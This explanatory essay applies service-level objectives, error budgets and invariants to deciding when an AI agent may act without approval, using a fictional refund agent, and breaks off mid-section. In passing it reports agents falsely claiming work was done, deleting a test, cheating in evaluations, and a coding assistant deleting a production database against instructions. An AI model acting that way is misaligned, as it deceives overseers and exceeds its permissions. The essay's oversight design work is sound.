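# Service-level objectives and invariants as conditions for giving an AI agent more autonomy

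## Service-level objectives, invariants and levels of autonomy

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It might look up orders, edit a database, run code or pay out money. An organisation that uses one has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval first. Requiring approval for every action is the cautious way to start, but it uses up the staff time the agent was meant to save, so eventually someone proposes dropping the requirement for part of the work. The organisation then needs a rule for deciding when to agree.

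One such rule borrows from site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large online services. The agent must meet measured targets for the results of its work (service-level objectives), and certain limits must hold whatever the agent decides (invariants). If it meets both conditions, it may act alone more often, and if it fails either, it goes back to asking for permission.

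### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, defines a service-level indicator (SLI) as a "carefully defined quantitative measure of some aspect" of a service. Examples include response time and the share of requests that fail. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, from the companion workbook, recommends writing every indicator as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. Every indicator then falls between 0% and 100%, and one set of monitoring tools can handle them all.

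A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for an indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests answered successfully over four weeks. The indicator is a measurement; the objective records a decision about how good is good enough. (A service-level agreement, or SLA, is something else again: a contract with users that attaches a consequence, often a rebate, to missing the target.)

Google insists that the reliability target should be below 100%. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, each further step in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one. New features and updates cause more outages than anything else, so a team that had to deliver perfect reliability could never change its service.

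Once a team accepts a target below 100%, it has accepted some failures, and it can count them. The error budget is 100% minus the SLO. Google Cloud's *alerting on budget burn rate* gives it as a number of events:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × eligible events in the period

With a 99.9% objective and 3 million requests in four weeks, the error budget is 3,000 failures. An outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half of it.

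The burn rate shows how quickly the error budget is being used up. It is the observed failure rate divided by the failure rate that the SLO allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly the SLO period. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives the example of a 30-day budget, which lasts 15 days at a burn rate of 2 and three days at a burn rate of 10.

These definitions date from the book's first edition and the workbook. On its *Site Reliability Engineering* page, Google now announces a completely rewritten second edition, which also covers AI's effect on the field.

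### What the error budget was for

Google introduced the error budget to settle disputes between product developers, who earned credit for shipping quickly, and reliability engineers, who earned it for keeping services up and so had a reason to resist every change. The two groups argued over how much testing was enough and how long to try a release on a small share of traffic. Google admits that the outcome could depend on who negotiated better.

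The budget replaced the argument with a number. Product managers set the objective, and an independent monitoring system measures what the service delivers. While some budget remains, the team may release changes. When failures have used it up, releases stop and the team works on testing and repair until the service recovers. Google also describes a gentler approach, in which the team slows its releases or rolls some back as the budget runs low. When developers see that the budget is nearly gone, they tend to ask for more testing themselves, since they don't want to delay their own launch. This works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

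That authority usually rests on a written policy. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets one out for a game service. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the highest priority. The team must also formally review any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. Thurgood justifies the freeze on the grounds that changes account for roughly 70% of outages.

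*Engineering Error Budgets*, the policy in use at the software-hosting company GitLab, sets an availability target of 99.95%, which allows 20 minutes of failure in every 28 days. A team that exceeds this budget must put reliability ahead of new features, and exceeding it three months in a row can bring further restrictions. GitLab grants exceptions for pressing business reasons, but each must have named approvers and a review date.

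### From releases to refunds

The same arithmetic could apply to actions an agent takes without approval, as well as to software releases. The organisation sets an objective for the agent's decisions, counts the wrong ones, and lets the agent act alone while error budget remains.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose exactly this. Their budget is (1 − SLO) multiplied by the number of decisions, and they write the agent's autonomy at time *t* as a function of the budget that remains:

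a(t) = g(B_remaining(t)), where g never decreases as the remaining budget grows

The equation means that an agent with more budget left never gets less autonomy. It doesn't specify the steps or their size. The paper's three empirical studies cover failure records, available tools and the maturity of public deployments, but none tests whether adjusting autonomy this way makes failures fewer or milder. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) similarly describes autonomy for coding agents as a "budgeted privilege", and adds budgets for money and reviewers' attention to the one for risk. An agent can be well within its risk budget and still produce more work than people have time to review.

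This fictional example, with invented figures, illustrates the rule. An online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads each request, looks up the order and drafts a decision, and a member of staff approves it before any money moves. The agent handles 400 requests a day, or 12,000 in 30 days. The shop is considering whether to let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval. These refunds form an action class, a group of actions with similar risk that the shop measures and authorises together.

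The shop's objective is for 98% of the agent's decisions over 30 days to be correct. The error budget is therefore 2% of 12,000 decisions, or 240 wrong decisions, an average of eight a day.

| Burn rate | Share of decisions wrong | Wrong decisions per day | Time until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8 | 30 days |
| 2 | 4% | 16 | 15 days |
| 10 | 20% | 80 | 3 days |
| 50 | 100% | 400 | about 14 hours |

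The last row is the worst case. With a 98% objective, the burn rate cannot go above 50, because at 50 every decision is wrong.

The analogy between a release freeze and restricting an agent's autonomy is imperfect. A release freeze removes a cause of failures, since changes cause most outages. The refund agent keeps making the same mistakes in its drafts after it loses autonomy, but a person now reviews the drafts before they affect the customer's money. Someone still has to find out why the agent makes those mistakes.

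The incentives also differ. Google's developers police themselves because they want to ship new features. The agent has no such motive, so the pressure has to fall on whichever team wants it to run with less supervision. That team will also want to excuse some of the errors by blaming a stale order record or a broken payment link. Google counts a network outage against a service's error budget even though the developers didn't cause it. The same rule suits the refund agent, because a customer who receives the wrong amount is no better off if the database was at fault.

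The largest difference is in how failures are counted. A server log records a failed request automatically, but no log entry shows whether a refund was the right one. Google says every system should track correctness, but adds that ensuring it is usually not the reliability engineers' job. Correctness is most of an agent's job, so the shop needs an outcome-based objective. It should measure whether the customer got the refund that the policy and the facts called for, rather than uptime or the agent's own report that it finished the task.

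### Limits with no quota

An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times. Where an objective permits a quota of failures, an invariant permits none, and a component outside the agent enforces it. The refund agent has four:

- It makes no payment above $50 without a person's approval.
- It makes no second payment for the same order.
- It pays only to the account that the customer originally paid from.
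- It pays out at most $5,000 a day in total.

The term "invariant" comes from programming. In Bertrand Meyer's method of Design by Contract, a programmer states what must be true before a piece of code runs, what must be true afterwards, and what must stay true throughout, and the program checks these statements as it runs. This works well for software that gives the same output for the same input, which a language model may not do. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts the method by turning invariants into prohibitions that a control point outside the model enforces.

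Only a mechanism outside the agent can uphold an invariant. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what agents consume, distinguishes two ways of holding an agent to a limit. The operator can state the limit in the model's instructions, which is worth doing, though the model may ignore it. Or a separate layer can intercept the agent's actions and halt it, whether or not it cooperates. An invariant is therefore more than an objective set at 100%, because it needs something that stops the action first, while an objective counts failures after they happen.

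All four of the shop's invariants suit such a layer, because a short conventional program can check each one against the order record and a running total without judging the customer's story.

Some writers put a third kind of rule between the objective and the invariant. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) divides an agent's constraints into hard and soft. A single violation of a hard constraint makes a step non-compliant, while a violation of a soft constraint is tolerable if the agent recovers within a bounded window. Suppose the refund agent wrongly turns down a request for $30, then reverses its decision and pays within the hour. That would be tolerable under a soft constraint, but an objective on first decisions would still count it as one of the 240. Counting it is safer when deciding how much autonomy to give an agent, because frequent corrections are useful evidence about the agent's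 judgement.

Song's template contract holds the same agent to both zero tolerance and a quota. It requires a 100% pass rate on safety rules across repeated trials of each test scenario, and at least 95% on quality rules.

### Why a scheme needs both

Suppose the shop had only the invariants. The agent could pay $20 each to 250 people a day who had no right to a refund. Every payment would be under $50, made once per order and sent to the original account, and the daily total would be exactly $5,000. After 30 days the shop would have lost $150,000 without the agent breaching any invariant. The agent could also refuse every request, which would keep it within all four limits but leave the shop with 400 angry customers a day. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that stopping can preserve safety but block completion, so it specifies a task by listing the required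 invariants separately from the outcome the agent has to achieve.

Adding more invariants would not close the gap, because deciding whether a jacket arrived torn or whether a late parcel deserves a full refund takes judgement. The shop needs the agent for these decisions because a short program, such as an invariant check, could not make them reliably.

If the shop had only the objective, an agent that decided 11,999 requests correctly and sent $40,000 to a stranger on the remaining one would score above 99.99%. It would have used one of its 240 allowed errors. The indicator would count that payment the same as a refund that was two dollars short.

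In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured agents' consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but left safety out of the overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would score very well on average, so they treat safety violations separately, as hard constraints. One of their motivating cases is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. This case is a reason to set limits that allow no violations, and just as strong a reason not to rely on instructions to enforce them.

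Weighting each error by its cost, so that the $40,000 payment used up the whole budget at once, is sensible for many purposes, but the objective would still register the loss only after the money had gone. Counting errors is enough when the shop can absorb and correct them, but it has to prevent the ones it can't absorb. Reliability engineers already made this distinction for ordinary software. In Google's example, engineers would promptly fix a contacts application that sometimes failed to show profile pictures while keeping it running, but they would take the whole service down if it showed a user's private contacts to somebody else.

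Together the two controls put a rough ceiling on what the shop can lose. If all 240 errors in the budget were unjustified payments of $50, they would cost $12,000, at which point the shop takes approval back from the agent. If serious errors happen too fast for anyone to count, the daily limit caps losses at $5,000 until the next morning. The $12,000 figure assumes that the shop notices errors as they occur.

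Invariant breaches must be counted separately from the error budget. Telukunta and colleagues count policy breaches and scope violations against the same budget as ordinary failures. Their framework does have separate guardrails for the individual agent, but on its own the budget rule would allow an agent a few breaches after a good month. The refund agent's budget of 240 errors covers wrong judgements about refunds, but not a second payment on the same order.

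### Autonomy as a design choice

All this assumes that the shop is free to decide how much the agent does alone, regardless of the agent's capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) defend that assumption in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers have it operate without the user's involvement, and treat it as a decision separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let a modest one run unattended if its task is narrow enough. Their example of the latter is an agent that can only use a calculator but does so all day in the background. Their five levels are named after the role that remains for the user.

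| User's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request; the user plans and directs the work | Full control of the workflow |
| Collaborator | Plans and carries out tasks alongside the user | Can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice and preferences | Can give feedback, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly |
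| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies what is missing and signs off on actions marked in advance |
| Observer | Plans and acts alone throughout | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The essay's method for measuring autonomy does not fully keep to this separation. It proposes running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding help step by step until the agent passes some threshold. The amount of help needed determines the agent's level, and an agent that passes alone gets the highest. This procedure measures capability, because it finds the most autonomy an agent can *handle* on those tasks, and an organisation might reasonably grant much less.

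Companies do grant some systems less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a team from ExxonMobil, rates each system on what it can do and on what the company allows. One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue that goal unsupervised, but the company has a person monitor it and approve consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt downstream systems. Another system helps engineers who work through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company limits it to giving advice because a wrong decision about equipment down a well is largely irreversible.

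The ExxonMobil framework uses a risk questionnaire to set an agent's level of autonomy, and the company may raise that level as "operational confidence grows". The framework gives no numerical threshold, so reviewers decide how much confidence is enough and what evidence supports it. Objectives and invariants could supply those criteria. They would also guard against the easy mistake of giving an agent more autonomy because a stronger model has come out. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

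The resulting arrangement is usually called bounded autonomy, meaning that the agent can act without approval within limits it cannot change. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that the term has become more common in industry, and cites advice from the database company MongoDB that agents should progress through graduated levels of authority. Google takes a similar approach with the agents that help run its own systems. According to Google's *AI in SRE*, these agents start at levels where a person approves their actions.

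In the terms of Feng and colleagues' essay, the shop's staff are approvers today, though they sign off on every payment and not just the consequential ones. Feng and colleagues warn that people in this role can slide into rubber-stamping, and a clerk facing 400 drafts a day, nearly all of them correct, has little reason to read each one closely. The proposal would keep the staff as approvers for refunds above $50 and make them something close to observers below it. Unlike the essay's observer, they could restore the approval requirement for that action class while the agent carries on with its other work. For this reason, the shop sets an autonomy level for each action class and not for the agent as a whole. The same agent could pay a $30 refund alone but wait for a clerk to approve a $70 one.

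## Choosing the outcomes to measure and the targets to set

The usual indicators for an online service are uptime (the share of time it is available) and latency (the time it takes to respond). Both are easy to collect, but neither shows whether a customer got the right refund.

commercetools' *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents* illustrates the gap. commercetools, which sells software for running online shops, commits to 99.0% availability in each calendar month. Its agent counts as available when it accepts a well-formed request and returns a response in the agreed format without a server error. The agreement states that availability does not cover correct output, success at the task or latency. It also excludes changes in the behaviour of other companies' language models, along with the accuracy and completeness of what those models produce.

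At 99.0% availability, the agreement allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month, and it sets no limit on wrong answers. A refund agent that turned down every customer in a correctly formatted message would count as 100% available. The exclusions are understandable, since a vendor does not write its customers' refund policies and cannot control another company's model, but they mean the shop has to measure correctness itself. An agent that skips looking up the order will answer faster, so measuring latency can favor bad work. Telukunta and colleagues therefore count decision quality, task completion and cost per operation as parts of an agent's reliability, alongside availability.

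### Three layers of measurement

Uptime still matters because an agent can't help anyone while it is down. It belongs to the lowest of three layers, each with its own indicators and its own people to fix problems.

| Layer | Indicators for the refund agent | Who fixes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: servers, networks, links to other systems | Share of requests answered, response time, failed calls to the order database | Platform engineers |
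| Model inference: the language model producing its output | Time to generate a response, share of malformed outputs, how often the system falls back on a backup model | The team that runs the model |
| Behaviour: what the agent decides and does | Share of refunds decided correctly, share of requests passed to a person | The team that owns the refund policy and the agent's instructions |

If the agent reads a 30-day return window as 60 days, it gets refunds wrong even though every server is healthy and every output is well formed, so the problem shows only in the behaviour layer. A stale order record produces the same wrong refunds, but the fault is in the infrastructure, and a team that watches only behaviour may waste days rewriting the agent's instructions.

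Some teams keep a separate error budget for each layer, so that each failure goes to the people who can repair it. Separate budgets are a poor basis for deciding how much autonomy the agent gets, though. If each of the three layers used up a 1% budget, every team would be within its limit, but 3% of refunds could go wrong, and the shop's objective allows only 2%. The shop therefore keeps its single budget of 240 wrong decisions for deciding on autonomy.

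### From a result to an indicator

A good indicator starts as a description of the desired outcome that does not mention the agent. For the shop, the outcome is that each customer receives the refund that the policy and the facts call for, or a refusal if they call for none. Google calls this description the indicator's specification, and calls the specification plus a way to measure it an implementation. One specification can have several implementations that differ in accuracy, coverage and cost. The shop could count complaints, count the drafts that clerks correct, or have senior staff re-examine a sample of decisions. Counting complaints costs least, but it misses excessive refunds because customers don't complain about them.

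The shop then has to find the system of record, the database that the business treats as authoritative. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines the outcome as the state of the environment when the agent stops. If an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a refund, the payment processor's ledger shows how much money moved and to which account. The order database shows what the customer paid, and the carrier's tracking data shows whether the parcel arrived.

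These records don't always show whether a refund was deserved, so a person or an LLM judge has to decide some cases, and an LLM judge makes errors of its own. Google suggests two ways to measure correctness in a data-processing system, and both apply here. A team can feed in cases with known answers and count the matches, or it can check a sample of real cases by an independent method too expensive to use on all of them. For the known answers, the shop could use stored requests that senior clerks have already settled, if those requests resemble the ones it receives every day.

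The next step is to define a good event. Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. The definition "a reasonable refund" would fail that test. The shop counts an event as good if the agent chose what the written policy requires (pay, refuse or pass to a person), the amount is right to the cent, and any payment reached the original account within two working days.

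Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. A shop might not want an agent to use a loophole in its refund policy, so it has to specify whether the agent may do so when it defines a good event.

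### Splitting the indicator by action class

An indicator that covers all the agent's work can hide a part of it that is going badly. Suppose that one month's 12,000 requests looked like this:

| Kind of request | Decisions | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned goods | 11,000 | 110 | 99% |
| Damage claims | 1,000 | 130 | 87% |
| All requests | 12,000 | 240 | 98% |

The agent meets its 98% objective exactly, yet it gets more than one damage claim in eight wrong. There are so many more easy returns than claims that the overall rate stays on target. A shop with these figures should make damage claims a separate action class and keep requiring a person's approval for them, whether or not it still requires approval for returns.

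Real agents perform unevenly. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organisations for a working day, on 100 everyday tasks, with language models playing their colleagues. The agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical, but 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. A model's score on a broad index of general capability correlated strongly with its results on the other checks (0.87) but weakly with whether it kept confidences (0.30). An organisation therefore can't infer from an agent's good results on one class, or from its general ability, that it will do well on another.

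Requests in each class need to be similar in risk, but splitting them too finely leaves classes too small to measure. A class with 40 requests a month and a 98% objective has a monthly error budget of 0.8 mistakes, so a single mistake would exceed it.

### Counter-measures

The agent, or the team that tunes it, can improve one number while making something it leaves out worse. In the month above, the agent could hand all 1,000 damage claims to the clerks, giving them about 33 more cases a day. If the score then excluded those claims, it would rise from 98% to 99% even though the agent's decisions had not improved.

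The shop closes this gap by counting every request. Passing a case to a person is correct if the policy reserves the case for one, and wrong otherwise. The shop also tracks three other indicators, each with a limit, to catch improvements that only move the problem elsewhere.

| Counter-measure | Limit over 30 days | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate: requests passed to a person | 5%, or 600 requests | The agent is avoiding hard cases |
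| Rework rate: decisions that someone reopens | 1%, or 120 decisions | The agent is closing cases too early |
| Average cost of running the agent per request | $0.50 | The agent is making repeated or wasteful attempts |

With correctness, that makes four indicators, within Google's advice to choose five types or fewer.

The objective should also count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately. Suppose 1,200 of the month's 12,000 requests have no merit. If all 240 errors were payments on those requests, the agent would be paying one in five of them and still meeting its objective. An agent that never paid a request without merit but wrongly refused 240 honest customers would get the same score. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". When its staff tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times, they included questions that needed a search and questions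 that didn't, because a test with only the first kind would reward searching for everything.

The two kinds of error may also improve at different rates. When Barres and colleagues let models reason for longer, failures on checks that required an action fell by 30%, but failures on checks that forbade one fell by only 10%. An agent with more time to reason might therefore miss fewer deserved refunds but still pay nearly as many undeserved ones.

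Nobl9, which sells software for managing SLOs, recommends comparing the cost of each recurring workflow only with that workflow's own history, and flagging runs above its 95th percentile. It also suggests counting how often users have to redirect an agent before it does what they want. The shop could count replies in which customers dispute a decision. That count would be quick to collect and would need no judge, but it would miss the same problems that complaints miss.

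### Setting the target

The cost of an error puts a floor under the target. Checking a decision is worthwhile when the check costs less than the errors it prevents, which gives a simple limit if the person checking catches every error:

highest tolerable error rate = cost of checking one decision ÷ cost of one wrong decision

A clerk paid $30 an hour takes three minutes to check a draft, which costs $1.50. If a wrong decision costs $50, having clerks check every draft is cheaper than accepting the mistakes once the error rate exceeds 3%, so the objective should be at least 97%. A wrong refusal may cost the shop more than $50 if the customer never returns, but the 98% objective is strict enough as long as the average error costs no more than $75. For a $500 refund, the tolerable error rate falls to 0.3% and the objective rises to 99.7%, which is a good reason to put large refunds in a separate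 action class.

The human baseline is the performance the shop accepted before it had an agent. If senior staff re-examine old decisions and find that the clerks got 97.5% right, an objective of 100% would hold the agent to a higher standard than the clerks met. The people and agents being compared must do the same kind of work. Barres and colleagues, for example, had 54 professionals do the same simulated workdays as the agents. The average agent beat the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did no better. Matching the clerks may also be too low a target, because one agent can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of decisions before anyone notices, whereas different clerks make different mistakes.

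The third piece of evidence is an observed baseline, the agent's own record over a trial period. In Google's example, a mobile game's servers answered 3,557,865 of 3,663,253 requests successfully over four weeks, or 97.123%, which the team rounds down to a starting objective of 97%. Google generally advises against copying a target from current performance, because a team whose service happens to be doing very well would commit itself to an unnecessarily strict target. It accepts the method when a team has no other information but does have a process for revising the target later. For an agent, the greater danger is a target that is too lax. If the shop set its objective at 91% because its agent was right 91% of the time, the agent would meet the objective while the shop lost money.

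The refund agent therefore spends a 30-day baseline period with clerks still approving every payment. Senior staff re-examine the agent's decisions to measure correctness, because a clerk who is rubber-stamping will approve the mistakes too. They find 98.3% of the decisions correct. The rate for damage claims is close to the rate for other refunds, so refunds up to $50 can stay a single action class. The shop rounds down to set a target of 98%, which is above both the cost floor of 97% and the clerks' 97.5%. At its baseline rate, the agent would make about 204 errors a month, within the budget of 240.

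Software for governing agents may come with default targets, as Microsoft's toolkit does, but a default can't reflect what a wrong refund costs this shop. Google wants each objective to have an owner with the authority to trade reliability against speed. Here that person might be the head of customer service, who is responsible for both customer satisfaction and the clerks' hours.

### Accuracy and reliability

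An agent's share of correct decisions doesn't show whether it would decide the same request the same way tomorrow, or whether it notices when it is likely to be wrong. The shop would want to know both before it stops requiring approval. Rabanser and colleagues, in a paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to identify four dimensions of reliability. They defined twelve metrics for these dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1.

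| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether repeated runs use similar kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and other resource use are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail or time out |
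| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these together, from the squared gap between confidence and result |
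| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the model's adjustable randomness turned off where possible. The team also reworded the instructions, gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, changed data formats and asked the agents to rate their own confidence.

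Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Most agents handled failing tools well but handled reworded requests less well, which is a problem for a shop because its customers all write differently. Calibration had improved in recent models. Discrimination had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and even on τ-bench most models' confidence was little better than chance at identifying failures. The shop should therefore be wary of a rule that lets the agent make payments whenever its confidence is high. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation on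 τ-bench.

#### Outcome consistency

For outcome consistency, let p̂ₜ be the share of runs of task *t* that succeed, and T the number of tasks:

C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With five runs, four successes give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The preprint's formula gave every task with mixed results a 0 because it used the wrong estimate of variance. The team corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

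Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each decides the same ten stored refund requests five times and is right 60% of the time. The first agent gets the same six requests right in every run and the other four wrong, so its consistency is 1. The second gets each request right in three of the five runs, which gives a consistency of 0.04. The shop could study the first agent's four failures, find what they have in common and send such requests to a clerk. It can't isolate the second agent's errors this way, and that agent might give different answers to two customers with identical claims.

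An agent that always fails a task scores as high on outcome consistency as one that always succeeds, so the metric means little unless accuracy is reported with it. On the tracker, the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that is right three times as often scores 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of tackling a task.

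Newer models still solve many tasks in some runs but not in others. In *CoworkerBench*, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort solved 84.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 50.0% in all three. If each attempt independently succeeds 75% of the time, as in Anthropic's illustration, the chance of three successes in a row is about 42%.

#### Safety as a separate condition

The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score on its own:

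safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to the worst violation in the task. If an agent causes the most severe kind of harm in one of every hundred tasks, its safety score is 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99. If its other three scores average 0.85, adding safety as a fourth would raise its overall score to 0.885. The team keeps safety as a hard constraint because including it in the average could make an agent look better even though it had caused catastrophic harm.

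#### Limits of the evidence, and what it implies for autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They relied on an LLM judge to find safety violations. They also turned randomness off, which may have made the agents look steadier than they would be in use, and they did not test deliberate attacks. The choice of metrics and weights is partly a matter of taste. For example, a brainstorming tool should give different answers each time.

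Reliability is worth measuring separately from capability because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways, as the two refund agents do. The team accepts that separate measurement would be pointless for a model capable enough never to be wrong.

Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Applying this definition requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and known operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents in general have none of these. A single action class comes much closer to meeting these requirements. The shop has defined a wrong refund, can count the kinds of request that arrive, and controls most of the systems the agent uses. Its own measurements on refunds up to $50 are therefore better evidence about this agent than any benchmark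 score.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, and that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into production. They stress that meeting these levels is necessary but not sufficient. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer could review each suggestion. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable if it works alone. The refund agent's 98.3% is good enough while an attentive clerk reads every draft, but without the clerk about seven wrong decisions a day would go straight to customers.

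## Judging whether the agent's work was right

The refund agent's 98.3% depends on the judgment of senior staff, who re-examined its decisions and labeled each one right or wrong. The error budget and the burn rate depend on the same kind of label. If whoever labels the decisions misses half the wrong refunds, an agent that makes 400 mistakes in a month appears to have made 200, and the shop believes it is within its budget of 240.

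### Why the agent's own report does not count

The easiest label to get is the agent's own statement that it handled the request correctly. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied 45 real sessions with coding agents and found 322 to-do items that an agent had marked complete after editing code. For 186 of them (57.8%), the work was not verified between the edit and the agent marking the item complete, so although the work may have been correct, the mark was not evidence of that.

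Outright misreporting is rarer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real sessions and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the public ones and 0.1% of those from Zhang's organisation, Transluce. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. The 1.8% rate is close to the limit in the shop's objective, which allows only 2% of decisions to be wrong for any reason.

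Asking the agent directly doesn't solve the problem. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes questioning models that had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, in which case even an honest report wouldn't help. For example, a refund agent that reads a 30-day return window as 60 days will sincerely report that it followed the policy.

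Vudathala (2026), in *Agentic AI Reliability*, advises testers to check the state the agent changed and not to rely on the agent's account of its work.

### Other sources of labels

The shop has five other sources of labels. The costs and delays below are invented, like all its figures.

| Source | Delay | Cost per decision | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| System of record | Up to two days | Almost nothing | Shows what the shop paid, not always what it owed |
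| Complaints and reversals | Days to weeks | Nothing extra | Misses refunds that were too generous |
| Clerks' corrections | Minutes | $1.50 | Depends on how closely the clerks read |
| Random audits by senior staff | A few days | $7 | Small, but the sample contains few mistakes |
| LLM judge (a language model that grades the agent's work) | Seconds | A few cents | Varies with the agent, the instructions and the records it sees |

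An auditor can use the system of record to settle questions of fact, such as whether the shop paid twice, but only if the agent can't write to it. If the agent adds a note to the order saying that the customer sent a photo of the damage, an auditor who relies on that note is accepting the agent's own report. The payment processor's ledger and the carrier's tracking data are safer because other companies maintain them.

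Complaints come from only one side, and they also arrive late. A customer may dispute a refusal five weeks after the decision, when the 30-day period has already closed, so the shop has to be willing to revise that period's score.

Clerks now check every draft and correct any mistakes, but the shop is considering whether to stop requiring approval. Those corrections would end as soon as it did. An organisation that had measured its agent only by corrections would then have no way to measure the agent's work just as it gained autonomy.

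Random audits can continue, with senior staff picking 20 of each day's 400 decisions after the agent has made them and working through each case from the original request. At ten minutes each and $42 an hour, the month's 600 audits cost $4,200, compared with $18,000 for clerks to check all 12,000 drafts. The selection has to be random because auditing only disputed cases would measure the error rate for those cases, not for all decisions.

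Auditors make mistakes too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that two experts who both labelled 84 runs by web-browsing agents agreed on 89.3% of them. The audit form should hide any existing verdict until the auditor has recorded their own. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, showed the LLM judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people's answers towards it.

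### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An LLM judge can read all 12,000 decisions for less than the price of the audits, so it is tempting to use its count of wrong decisions as the score. The judge will miss some wrong decisions and flag some correct ones. Correcting for both requires four quantities:

- The flagged rate is the share of all decisions that the judge flags as wrong.
- Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags.
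- Specificity is the share of correct decisions that it leaves unflagged.
- The true rate is the share of decisions that really are wrong.

The judge's flags consist of the mistakes it catches plus its false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives:

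true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

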